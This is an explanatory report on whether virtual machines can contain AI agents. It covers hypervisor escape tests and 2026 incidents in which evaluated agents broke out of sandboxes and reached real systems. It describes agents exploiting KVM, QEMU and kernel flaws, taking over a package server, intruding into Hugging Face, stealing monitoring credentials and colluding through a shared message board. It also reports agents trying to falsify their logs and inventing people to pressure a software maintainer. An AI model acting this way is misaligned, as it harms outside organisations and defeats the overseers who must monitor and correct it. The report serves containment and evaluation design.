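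In some AgentEscapeBench tasks, the agent must try to escape from gVisor, a Firecracker microVM or a full VM run by QEMU, and the benchmark places these sandboxes inside another VM for safety. The design has been published, but apparently no scores have. Whether agents can escape such sandboxes is a pressing question, since Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) argues that a VM alone can no longer be trusted to hold a sufficiently advanced agent.

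## Attacks on the virtual machine layer itself

On Linux, the hypervisor usually has two parts. KVM, which is part of the Linux kernel, uses processor support to run each VM and keep its memory separate. QEMU, an ordinary program on the physical host, supplies the simulated disks, network cards and displays. Firecracker replaces QEMU in a microVM but still relies on KVM. An agent that controls a VM can therefore attack the program that simulates its devices, KVM, or any other part of the host's kernel that handles the VM's traffic.

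In August 2026, Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits set an agent to do exactly that.

### Three rounds on a Debian workstation

Dinaburg had preview access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model that OpenAI trained to find zero-days and build exploits. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI offers it only to vetted security professionals. It completed 95% of the requests on OpenAI's benchmark of higher-risk hacking requests, compared with 1.5% for the standard GPT-5.6 with its safeguards on. Refusals lowered some models' scores on SandboxEscapeBench, but they were unlikely to limit this model.

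The target was the QEMU/KVM virtual machine that Dinaburg would normally use as a sandbox, on his development machine running Debian 12. He told the agent that it was in a hacking contest and had to break out of the VM and read a flag file. After each round, he removed the weaknesses the agent had used. In the table, "upstream" means a project's own latest source code, not the version a Linux distribution packages.

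| Round | State of the host | What the agent used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As Dinaburg normally ran it | A recently disclosed KVM flaw with no public exploit | The host froze before the escape was complete |
| 2 | Latest Debian 12 kernel | Two flaws in the VM's networking library, both fixed upstream | Read and write access to the host's memory, enough for an escape |
| 3 | QEMU and the networking library rebuilt from upstream source | Three zero-days and one kernel flaw fixed upstream but not in Debian | A reliable escape |

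Trail of Bits counts all three rounds as escapes, though the first was a near miss. The agent built its own exploit within about an hour, but the exploit crashed the machine. Dinaburg has no doubt that the agent would have got it working with more revision, and he is probably right, since another researcher had already demonstrated an escape through the same flaw.

The third round took much longer, with sessions of about 12 hours. The agent first tried a printing service on the host, but a Linux security module blocked it. It then tried to read the host's memory through flaws in the processor and found the method too unreliable. After that it searched the source code of the host kernel, QEMU and their libraries for new bugs. According to CyberInsider, the final attack combined a flaw in one of QEMU's simulated devices, two in KVM's memory management and one in the networking library's packet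 handling. Dinaburg's main job was to restart the machine when the agent froze it.

### One workstation and one model

Dinaburg ran the agent on the host, the machine it was trying to break into, and gave it a login to the VM, because he expected failed attacks to crash the VM and didn't want each crash to end the run. He accepted that the agent might cheat, since he could check any final exploit and the host held nothing important.

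This arrangement helped the agent because a program on the host can look up the exact versions of the kernel and QEMU, which an agent confined to the VM would have to infer. The restarts also helped, because the agent lost only time when an attack failed. In a monitored escape test, the first frozen host would end the run and prompt an investigation.

The host also had its protections against processor flaws switched off, but this doesn't seem to explain any of the results, because the agent gave up on those flaws. The use of Debian 12 matters more, since it was already the previous stable release. Dinaburg chose it because it changes slowly, which also means some fixes reach it late or not at all.

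The test used one machine and one model, and it had no matched run with the agent confined to the VM. Its "three out of three" result therefore can't establish a success rate.

Much of the result still stands, because the zero-days were in the software regardless of where the agent ran. The source code of QEMU and KVM is public, so a confined agent that had downloaded it could study the same code. Knowing the host's configuration probably saved the agent time and prevented some crashes, but it is less likely to have determined whether the agent could escape the VM.

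The second round matters most for anyone running a VM today, because the agent needed no new flaw. It found a published fix that the developers had not labelled as a security fix, worked out which bug it fixed, and combined that bug with a known one. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes a similar case from April 2026, in which Claude used a QEMU flaw to read QEMU's memory from inside the guest. QEMU's developers had fixed the flaw in version 11 but not in the version 10 series.

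### Firecracker and the kernel beneath it

Dinaburg also ran the agent against Firecracker, the only environment it failed to escape, according to tl;dr sec's *VMs won't contain Cyber-capable Agents, AWS AI Security Analyst, Decompilers vs LLMs*, though it did freeze the host. Fame Systems' *Sandboxing Test* (2026) reports that Dinaburg thought the agent might have succeeded with more time, but that Firecracker was clearly a much harder target. The freeze is a reason to take the possibility of an escape seriously, because round 1 also ended in a frozen host and Dinaburg thought the agent was close.

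Vercel's commercial sandbox has nearly the same layout as a nested escape test. It runs each customer's code in a container inside a Firecracker microVM, enforces the network rules on the host, and assumes that hostile code already controls the microVM's kernel (Vercel, 2026). Vercel's chief technology officer used an open-weight model with no safeguards to try to escape the sandbox. The model did not escape, but it mapped the guest kernel, built a VM in which to reproduce its ideas, and wrote a program to search for crashes. In August, Vercel offered up to $1 million in total to anyone who could break out.

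Paulos Yibelo of pwn.ai found a way during that contest. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* places the flaw, which he named PwnEscape, in the host kernel's networking code rather than in Firecracker or KVM. That code has to process the packets that a VM sends. A VM could make the kernel alter part of a packet after checking it, and the kernel still relied on the earlier check. Removing simulated disks and displays does not protect against this kind of flaw as long as the microVM has a network card.

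Yibelo demonstrated only a leak of host memory on Vercel's production systems. Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* puts the leak at about 32 bytes per packet. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* explains that Yibelo took full control of a host on his team's own lab machines. There he ran Firecracker with full administrator rights and without its jailer. The jailer is a wrapper that strips the Firecracker process of most of its privileges, and production systems are supposed to use it. Amazon said that its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were not affected.

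Nobody has publicly shown a complete escape from a Firecracker microVM deployed as its developers intend. But the missing jailer offers little reassurance, because the jailer confines the Firecracker process, and an attacker who can already write to the host's memory may be able to attack the kernel directly.

PwnEscape also differs from the Trail of Bits test in who did the work. Yibelo's team relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model on which OpenAI built the cyber version, and spent less than $700 on it over three days. Because the researchers steered the search and checked the results themselves, PwnEscape is weak evidence about what an unaided agent would do, though it is good evidence that such flaws are now cheap to find.

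Firecracker's own code has also had flaws. Vulners' *CVE-2026-5747* lists a memory error that might let an administrator inside the microVM crash the Firecracker process or possibly run code on the host. Memory-safe languages reduce such errors but don't eliminate them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a way for a guest to corrupt host memory through a production VM program written in a memory-safe language, though the model could not turn it into a working escape.

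### Edera's test of its own product

Edera sells an alternative that does not use KVM. Each workload runs in a small VM, which the company calls a zone, on a hypervisor based on Xen, an older open-source project. Edera replayed SandboxEscapeBench's 18 scenarios against its product and published the results under the headline "Zero Escapes on Edera".

Edera ran 14 scenarios on a live cluster and assessed the other four on paper, because they needed a kernel version or a component that its product does not have. It counts 16 as blocked and one as mitigated. The remaining attack succeeded because the test configuration shared the host's filesystem with the zone, which let the workload read the host's password file and change its scheduled tasks. Edera treats this as the operator's mistake. That is a fair description of its product's limits, but the benchmark is largely meant to test such mistakes.

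A larger problem is that the scenarios were built to test containers, so most of them fail against any VM with its own kernel, including the outer VM that Marchand and colleagues already use. The replay confirms that a separate kernel stops container escapes, but it provides very little evidence about whether Edera's hypervisor is stronger than KVM.

Edera's second experiment is more relevant. Edera gave Claude Opus 4.6 administrator access inside a zone, the product's architecture documents and answers to any question it asked, and told it to read a flag on the host. The model worked for days and failed. But Opus 4.6 was a poor choice of attacker. Carlini and colleagues reported that it almost never succeeded at developing exploits on its own in Anthropic's internal tests, and that Mythos Preview did far better. Repeating the experiment with a model like GPT-5.6-Cyber would be much more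 informative, ideally if run by someone with no commercial interest in the result.

### Whether a virtual machine is enough

Trail of Bits concluded that nobody can now assume "a mere VM" will contain a sufficiently advanced agent. The security writer Bruce Schneier introduced the result with the words "It won't work" in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026). Five months before the test, UK AISI had said the hardened VM around SandboxEscapeBench kept successful breakouts harmless.

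Dinaburg's recommendations are more moderate than his title. In the passage that Schneier quotes, Dinaburg says an off-the-shelf VM is not enough because it exposes too much to attack. He advises moving to a stripped-down system such as Firecracker. On this reading, the test is evidence against general-purpose VMs on slowly updated hosts, but a minimal, patched microVM on dedicated hardware may still be good enough.

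Edera disputes the second half. In *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum*, it argues that Firecracker reduces the attack surface but still exposes the guest to KVM, and with it a large, general-purpose kernel that every VM on the machine shares. Edera has an obvious interest in this argument, and it discloses that Trail of Bits has audited its product. PwnEscape, disclosed afterwards, nevertheless supports the central point that a microVM is only as strong as the parts of the host kernel it can reach.

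A more hopeful argument is that the models that find these flaws can also help remove them. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), GPT-5.6-Cyber's successor developed exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, all of which OpenAI reported and the maintainers patched. TechCrunch put the cost at $1.2 million. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run, after a difficult transition.

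That may well be right for cloud services, but evaluators are in a worse position because they test new models. The agent inside the VM may be stronger than any model that has yet searched the hypervisor for bugs, in which case the test is the first serious attack on it.

The evidence clearly favours a minimal microVM over a general-purpose VM, but no published test justifies treating a microVM as the last line of defence against the strongest models. Evaluators should use a microVM and still plan for it to fail.

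### Seventy-six escaped agents

Even a very reliable barrier becomes more likely to fail at least once as the number of attempts grows. Mythos Preview escaped its container in 76 of 90 benchmark runs, and in those runs only the outer sandbox separated the escaped agent from the physical host. If each of those escapes independently had the same small chance *q* of ending in a breach, the chance of at least one breach was 1 − (1 − *q*)^76.

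| Assumed chance of a breach per exposure (*q*) | At least one breach in 76 exposures | At least one breach in 760 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.8% | 7% |
| 0.001 | 7% | 53% |
| 0.01 | 53% | Over 99.9% |

The last column is for repeating the same set of runs ten times, which is not unusual for a team that tests every new model version. To keep the risk below 1% over a single set of 76 exposures, *q* must be below about 1 in 7,600.

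These values of *q* are illustrations, since nobody has measured it. Even if all 76 agents had tried their hardest to reach the physical host and failed, *q* could still be as high as 3.9% at the 95% confidence level. The true value should be far lower for an agent that stops at the flag than for one that tries to reach the physical host, and it jumps whenever someone discloses a flaw that the evaluator hasn't patched.

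The assumption of independence is also wrong, because all 76 VMs run on the same hypervisor. Either every run is exposed to a flaw that the model can find, or none is. According to Gerke, PwnEscape's underlying error dates back to a 2008 version of Linux, so it would have been present in every run on an affected host.

Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that the hypervisor has a flaw within the model's reach, and that each escaped agent would then have a 20% chance of exploiting it. The average chance per exposure is still 1%, but the chance of at least one breach falls from 53% to about 5%. If the flaw exists, about 15 of the 76 agents get out.

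Assuming independence therefore overstates how likely a breach is, for a given average breach rate, and understates how bad it would be. Shared flaws also make it dangerous to start many runs at once. An evaluator who runs a few samples first, and checks the host and the outside logs before starting the rest, may catch a shared flaw while only a few agents have had access to it.

The layers can also share flaws. KVM is part of Linux, and the container host usually runs Linux too, so one bug in common code could help an agent escape both layers. Deliberately using an old kernel in the VM doesn't prevent this, since a bug from 2008 may be present in both kernels.

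### Patches, devices and dedicated machines

Patching fixes known flaws, which were enough for the second round of the Trail of Bits test. tl;dr sec quotes Dinaburg as now considering a distribution with rapid updates "a requirement", because a competent agent will find published fixes and build exploits from them before a slower distribution ships the patch. Linux developers accepted the PwnEscape fix on 8 October, but iTnews found that SUSE and Ubuntu were still working through their updates at the end of the month. Installing the fix also requires restarting the host. The simplest rule for evaluators is to run no escape tests between the publication of a relevant fix and the restart.

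Patching would not have stopped the third round, but removing devices might have helped. Both completed escapes involved the networking library, and PwnEscape also needs a network card. Running the VM without a card would have closed these three routes, though an agent as persistent as GPT-5.6-Cyber might have found others. This is a second reason, besides preventing attacks on other machines, to run escape tests without a network card where the task permits.

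Edera points out that Kata Containers, one of the runtimes available on METR's platform, uses QEMU by default. An operator who wants Firecracker's smaller set of devices therefore can't rely on the runtime's name and has to check which virtual machine monitor it is running.

The same applies to optional processor features. Januscape, the KVM flaw from round 1, went unnoticed for 16 years in code that most systems do not run. In SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, Jacob Krell, a cybersecurity director at Suzu Labs, explains that running one VM inside another brings that code back into use. A container in a VM does not need this feature, called nested virtualization, so the evaluator can turn it off on the physical host. Tests that put a microVM inside another VM generally need it, so they expose more of KVM to the agent.

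Dedicated hardware limits what an agent gains from a breach, though it does not make a breach less likely. If the physical host runs only the test, holds no useful credentials and is on a closed network, an agent that defeats the hypervisor reaches a machine that the evaluator can wipe and reinstall. For this to work, the harness has to run on a different computer. In the Trail of Bits test, Dinaburg could similarly risk three rounds of attacks on his workstation because there was little on it to lose.

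Trail of Bits' other advice includes fresh environments, short runs and active monitoring, according to CyberInsider. Short runs conflict with measuring what an agent can do on a budget of 100 million tokens. An evaluator can keep the long budget for the container and still limit the agent's time on the container host by ending the run as soon as the agent submits the correct flag. An agent that has escaped could attack the hypervisor before submitting the flag, so a time limit on the host should start when the outside monitors first detect the escape.

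## Incidents in which evaluations reached real systems

Dinaburg told his agent to break out of a VM, but in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all reported agents that reached other people's computers without being told to. These agents had been given other tasks, mostly hacking challenges, and went outside the test to complete them, without needing a hypervisor flaw.

An early sign of this came in 2024, when OpenAI's o1, while trying to solve a hacking challenge, read protected files through the misconfigured Docker control service that Marchand and colleagues mention. It didn't have to break the container that was meant to confine it, and it stayed within the evaluation's own systems.

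### OpenAI's package server

ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit and retrieve a flag. In July 2026, OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model trained to be very persistent. OpenAI switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full capabilities.

The sandbox had the main parts of a nested design. Each run had its own container inside a VM, and OpenAI set the network rules separately from the container. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package server. The server ran Artifactory, a commercial program that could fetch files from outside.

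By 26 May, agents had already used a flaw in that server to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this around the same time. A month later, agents in an ExploitGym run gave themselves administrator rights on the server. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about port scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced the scanning to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

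The agents continued until the server stopped working on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered the takeover, rebuilt the server with the known flaws blocked, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet again just after midnight (UTC) that night, this time through a zero-day.

During a test on 9 July, two agents separately broke out of their containers and gained full control of the surrounding VMs, though neither had been asked to escape. OpenAI's network rules stopped one of them from connecting to the internet directly, so it went through the package server.

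Once online, the agents found login tokens that Hugging Face users had publicly exposed. They used these tokens together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production workers, the programs that process datasets. They also gained administrator-level access to one connected cluster and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI's monitoring of the evaluation did not detect any of this. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by the agents, which were by then attacking OpenAI's infrastructure. Investigators who followed up on the alert found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' outside storage, and the two companies linked the agents to the intrusion on 20 July.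 The Decoder puts the delay at a week or more from the first problematic behaviour, but it was nearly eight weeks from the first successful use of the package server to reach the internet.

In the attack on OpenAI's own systems, agents read 956 stored secrets on 19 July, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A little over an hour later, they used a recently published kernel flaw to escape the package server's container and control the machine it ran on. They also opened new connections between OpenAI's cloud and the internet. A recorder outside the VM offers much less protection if the agent can obtain the credentials that control it.

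### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first blocked ExploitGym, removed the package server from the research environment and required every workload there to run in a microVM. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

OpenAI's longer plan covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Besides the two layers of network isolation, it requires high-risk code to run in VM-based sandboxes, and any service the sandboxes can still reach to be isolated, restricted or replaced. OpenAI is also adding sensors on the host machines and decoys that raise an alarm, and it plans to have its own models attack the environment regularly.

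The new stopping rule may matter as much as any of these barriers. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the monitoring tool raised an alert, but people let the run continue. Under the new rule, that alert might have ended the run almost two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, if OpenAI had classed it as severe.

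In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task also fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used its product's harness and system prompt. This is another reason to state the exercise's boundaries in an escape test's prompt.

### Impossible tasks and agents that cooperated

Broken tasks are a containment risk as well as a measurement error. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they had improvised on the package server.

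Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, examined the incident from OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart. By sharing what they learned, the agents reached results that none could have reached alone, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. An estimate of how likely one isolated agent is to escape would not account for this collaboration.

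Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring program worked. Here too, the investigators disagree with the usual account. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* says the agents went to extreme lengths to get the test solution. The agents had already worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could have produced a correct one without solving the task. They held back because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. The agents' ability to work out the flags is a good reason for escape tests to use random ones, as AgentEscapeBench does.

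Some agents tried to falsify the record of their own runs, and accounts differ on how far they succeeded. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent at some point ran a different command from the one it appeared to run, always on a small scale. Both reports could be true if the harness accurately logged a command that then did something else inside the sandbox.

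### The open path in a partner's environment

In Anthropic's incidents, the agents did not need an exploit to get out of their test environments, which were built by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers. Each agent's task was to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a flag. The agents were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup.

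Anthropic found three incidents in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
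- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

There was no barrier to break in these cases, although Chan (2026) describes them as a breakout in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

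Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI's disclosure. It began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The first review also missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. Anthropic found it in August while preparing transcripts for METR. The agent had tried to abandon the task when it could no longer reach its target, and it tried to abandon it seven more times later in the run. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

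In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September, it thought the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

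The second explanation is better supported, but the false statement in the prompt still gave the models an excuse. Anthropic now asks evaluators to say what is in scope and to write boundaries as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" remains clear even if the network turns out to be open, which would make the statement "You do not have internet access" false.

Anthropic also built a monitor that blocks a suspected escape attempt before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and has its unreleased models look for ways out of the virtualization software. A check of its recent internal evaluations found no case in which a model broke through its sandbox software to reach outside systems, though models had exploited several configuration mistakes. External partners can test unreleased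 models with reduced safeguards only if they follow new rules on isolation, checks before each run and live monitoring.

When Anthropic replayed the incidents, the new blocking monitors caught them reliably. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from that reasoning that nothing was real. Adding the network log would have given a reviewer model evidence of real connections independent of the agent's account.

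### AISI's deliberately open network

The outer VM stayed intact during AISI's incident. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI's agents were attacking cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for hacking tests. AISI ran the agents in VMs isolated from its other systems, but gave them internet access so that they could download tools. AISI had not told the agents to escape, and none tried to break out of the VM or attack AISI.

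In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The VMs also could not keep the runs separate, because the runs shared the public internet. One agent left public notes and reusable accounts on GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

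AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the alert came from general security monitoring three days after the behaviour began, because the evaluation itself was not being monitored.

Some of the agents had a faulty prompt that made the task look unsolvable within its limits. The prompt can't fully explain the misbehavior, since it also occurred in runs where agents had the instructions they needed. AISI has since decided that researchers must justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also building finer network controls into its cyber ranges, adding live monitoring that can block an action, and checking that tasks are solvable by the intended route.

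### Anthropic's suspension of live internet access

Anthropic's next disclosure, in October, was mostly about ordinary work on live websites. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Mythos Preview found a flaw after an analysis tool returned an error, and used it to run commands on a university's server. Other Claude models submitted real government forms, or used access tokens to get public data without paying the usual fee. No one had told the models to escape, and they had permission to use the internet. Their instructions and the limits on their web tools were supposed to restrict what they did there.

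On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police department says Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. It had previously done so only for some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the restriction will last until the company can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases in a replay, which is encouraging but weaker evidence that they would stop cases nobody has thought of.

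### Which barrier would have helped

| Incident | Would a VM around the container have stopped it? | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, 2024 | No, though a disposable VM could have limited the damage | Blocking the agent's access to the Docker control service |
| OpenAI's agents reaching the internet, July 2026 | No; they had a VM and took control of it | A package server with no route to the internet |
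| OpenAI's agents taking over the machine under the package server | Probably, if the server had run in its own VM | A prompt kernel update |
| Anthropic's runs in Irregular's environment | No; the network path was open | Blocking traffic by default and testing the path before the run |
| AISI's cyber ranges | No; the VM was in place and nobody attacked it | A short list of permitted hosts, or live monitoring |
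| Anthropic's tests on live websites | No; the agents had permission to go online | An offline copy of the sites, or monitoring that blocks actions |

A VM would probably have stopped only the attack through the kernel flaw, and it would have had to enclose a supporting service. Evaluators tend to isolate the agent and then give it access to a package server or cache with weaker protection. Every service the agent can reach needs isolation at least as strong as the agent's own.

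The VM is still needed despite these incidents. Two of OpenAI's agents took full control of the system around their containers. If those containers had run directly on a shared physical host, the agents could have controlled other people's runs as well. AISI's VMs may also have protected its internal systems, although no agent tested them.

For most of these cases, the simplest remedy was a closed network, which would have stopped the Irregular and AISI incidents without better monitoring. Monitoring matters more when the test needs some outside access or a permitted service has an unknown flaw. It also has to lead to action quickly. AISI's agents were active for about three days before an alert, and Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

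### Missing cases and unknown rates

The public record contains only incidents that somebody found and chose to disclose. OpenAI connected itself to the Hugging Face incident after Hugging Face had made it public, and Anthropic searched for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. A developer that has reported nothing may have had no incidents or may not have looked. Some known cases also have few public details. For example, Axios mentions another OpenAI model that escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, which OpenAI had disclosed a day before the Hugging Face case.

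The reported numbers are hard to interpret as rates. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, while Anthropic's July review found incidents in about 1 run in 23,500. Anthropic's total covers every run in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access, and it has not published how many of those had an open path. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from its figure about what an agent does once a path is open. AISI's total is clearer because all its agents had internet access, but some of its runs reused what earlier ones had left behind, so the ten cases it found are not independent.

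Simulations are less realistic than real incidents, but the number of runs is known. Anthropic built a fake internet around a hacking challenge that the agent could not solve within the rules. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The program that ran these tests was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the models acted harmfully only after correctly concluding that something in the environment was fake. The figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a real test will go wrong.

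Most of the evidence also comes from the organisations responsible. Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, but their investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. The accounts of the June decision to let the run continue and of the stolen monitoring credentials therefore rely on OpenAI's own statements. These admissions are more believable because they are embarrassing, but outsiders cannot tell what else the company might have left out. Anthropic has agreed to an investigation by METR that will include interviews with staff and transcripts from outside the period of its incidents.

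## What the isolation costs and how it changes the measurement

Closed networks and outside monitoring would have stopped most of these incidents, but they slow some of the agent's work and make some tests impossible. The best measurements of the slowdown come from METR, which timed its Kata sandboxes on Hawk. METR gave the sandbox half a CPU and ran loops that started one program after another. Programs have to wait for the recorder before they start on *lockdown*, but not on *open*.

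| Loops running at once | Starts per second on *lockdown* | Starts per second on *open* | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 35 | About 410 | About 12 times |
| 8 | About 190 | About 360 | About 2 times |
| 64 | Same as *open* | Same as *lockdown* | None |

With one loop, the wait adds about 26 milliseconds each time a program starts. An agent that ran a thousand simple commands would lose less than half a minute, but a large build that started 20,000 programs one at a time would take almost ten minutes instead of 50 seconds. The gap closes when many programs start together, probably because some can use the processor while others wait.

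SandboxEscapeBench limits an agent's tokens but not its time, so a slow build would not use up the budget. It could still lower the score if the harness cuts off long-running commands. Both sandboxes in METR's comparison were VMs, so the figures measure the overhead of recording, not how much slower a VM is than a plain container.

### Starting the machines

Cloud Hypervisor, which runs the VMs in Hawk's Kata setup, starts in under 100 milliseconds, according to its developers. The cloud company Northflank urges caution in comparing this with Firecracker's 125 milliseconds, because the two projects measured under different conditions. The developer thrashr888 compared Firecracker with Docker on the same Linux hardware and found that a Firecracker microVM was ready in 110 milliseconds and a Docker container in 155.

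That microVM originally took 961 milliseconds to start, and the developer reduced this by disabling drivers that the guest kernel didn't need. An evaluator who needs an old kernel with particular features enabled has less freedom to do this, so 961 milliseconds may be the better estimate for escape tests.

Kata takes longer because it also sets up a Kubernetes pod. RRCHNM's *Kata RuntimeClass for hostile workloads*, a set of planning notes from a digital history centre, gives estimates of 1 to 3 extra seconds per pod with QEMU and 0.5 to 1.5 with Cloud Hypervisor. The centre had not yet measured either delay.

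These delays are short compared with the length of a run. Marchand and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 Pro's runs on SandboxEscapeBench averaged about 509 minutes, although API errors inflated that figure. The runs behind Anthropic's four cyber incidents took between 10 and 34 hours. Preparing the disk can take longer than booting. METR warns that the first sandbox from a large image on a new machine may take a few minutes.

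Memory is a tighter limit because it determines how many runs can happen at once. RRCHNM sets aside 256 MiB per pod for Kata, so 90 simultaneous VMs would need about 22.5 GiB for Kata alone. Firecracker needs far less because its developers replaced QEMU, which *Firecracker* (2020) reports had more than 1.4 million lines of code. However, Firecracker's overhead excludes the memory used by the guest's kernel and programs, which an escape test also needs.

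An evaluator who wants to run a microVM inside a rented VM also needs nested virtualization, which Kubernetes lists as a requirement for the Kata version of its Agent Sandbox. The evaluator has to find a cloud provider that offers this feature or rent a whole physical server.

### Programs that will not run

Some limits stop a test, and others make an agent fail for reasons unrelated to its skill. The table lists both kinds of limit in Hawk's Kata sandboxes.

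| Limit | Possible effect on an escape test |
|---|---|
| No graphics processors | Hawk refuses the task |
| Only 64-bit Intel-type processors | Hawk refuses a task built for ARM machines |
| No 32-bit programs | An old exploit compiled for 32-bit systems will not start |
| The VM's memory limit includes the host's cache for its disk | Heavy disk use can end the run |
| About 8 GiB of data in and out over the VM's life | Large downloads can end the run |
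| Several kernel functions blocked on *lockdown* and *peer* | The agent cannot reach a flaw planted in one of them |

The last row would affect SandboxEscapeBench. One of its kernel tasks involves a flaw in the code that checks small programs users load into the kernel, and Hawk's filter blocks the system call that loads them. Any agent would fail that task on *lockdown*, however capable it was.

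The lack of graphics processors comes from Hawk's setup. According to Northflank, Cloud Hypervisor itself can give a VM access to one. METR has made the ban on 32-bit programs optional for Nitro, its other microVM runtime, but warns that a 32-bit program there can open a kind of connection that the sandbox otherwise forbids. Restoring compatibility often weakens isolation in this way, because each feature that an evaluator restores gives the agent more code to attack.

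### A budget for 90 runs

Model use for a full set of 90 SandboxEscapeBench runs might cost only $90, at about $1 per run. The table below adds the costs of isolation and people. The first column uses the original budget of 2.5 million tokens per run, and the second uses the later budget of 100 million.

| Item | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model use for 90 runs | $90 | $3,600 |
| Dedicated server | $45 | $380 |
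| Repeating crashed runs | $0 | $1,150 |
| Patching, network checks and a shutdown rehearsal | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Reading transcripts and logs | $1,500 | $5,800 |
| Total | $3,235 | $12,530 |

The calculation assumes that a long run costs 40 times as much as a short one because it has 40 times the tokens. The server costs $5 an hour and holds ten VMs at once. Short runs take an hour each, and long ones take 8.5 hours, as GPT-5.4 Pro's did. Staff cost $100 an hour and spend 16 hours on preparation, then 10 minutes reviewing each short run or 30 minutes on each long one. The server price and all the staff figures are illustrative.

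If the long runs crash as often in the repeats as they did with Claude Opus 4.6, which was 20 times in 90, an evaluator would need about 116 runs to get 90 usable ones. The sandbox often broke early, so a harness that detected the failure and stopped the run would avoid most of the token cost of crashed runs.

The server accounts for less than 4% of either total, even including the repeats. Staff time makes up 96% of the cost of the short runs and 59% of the long ones. Different assumptions would change these shares, but the server's share would stay small unless the hardware were far more expensive. It would therefore make little sense to drop the VM to save money.

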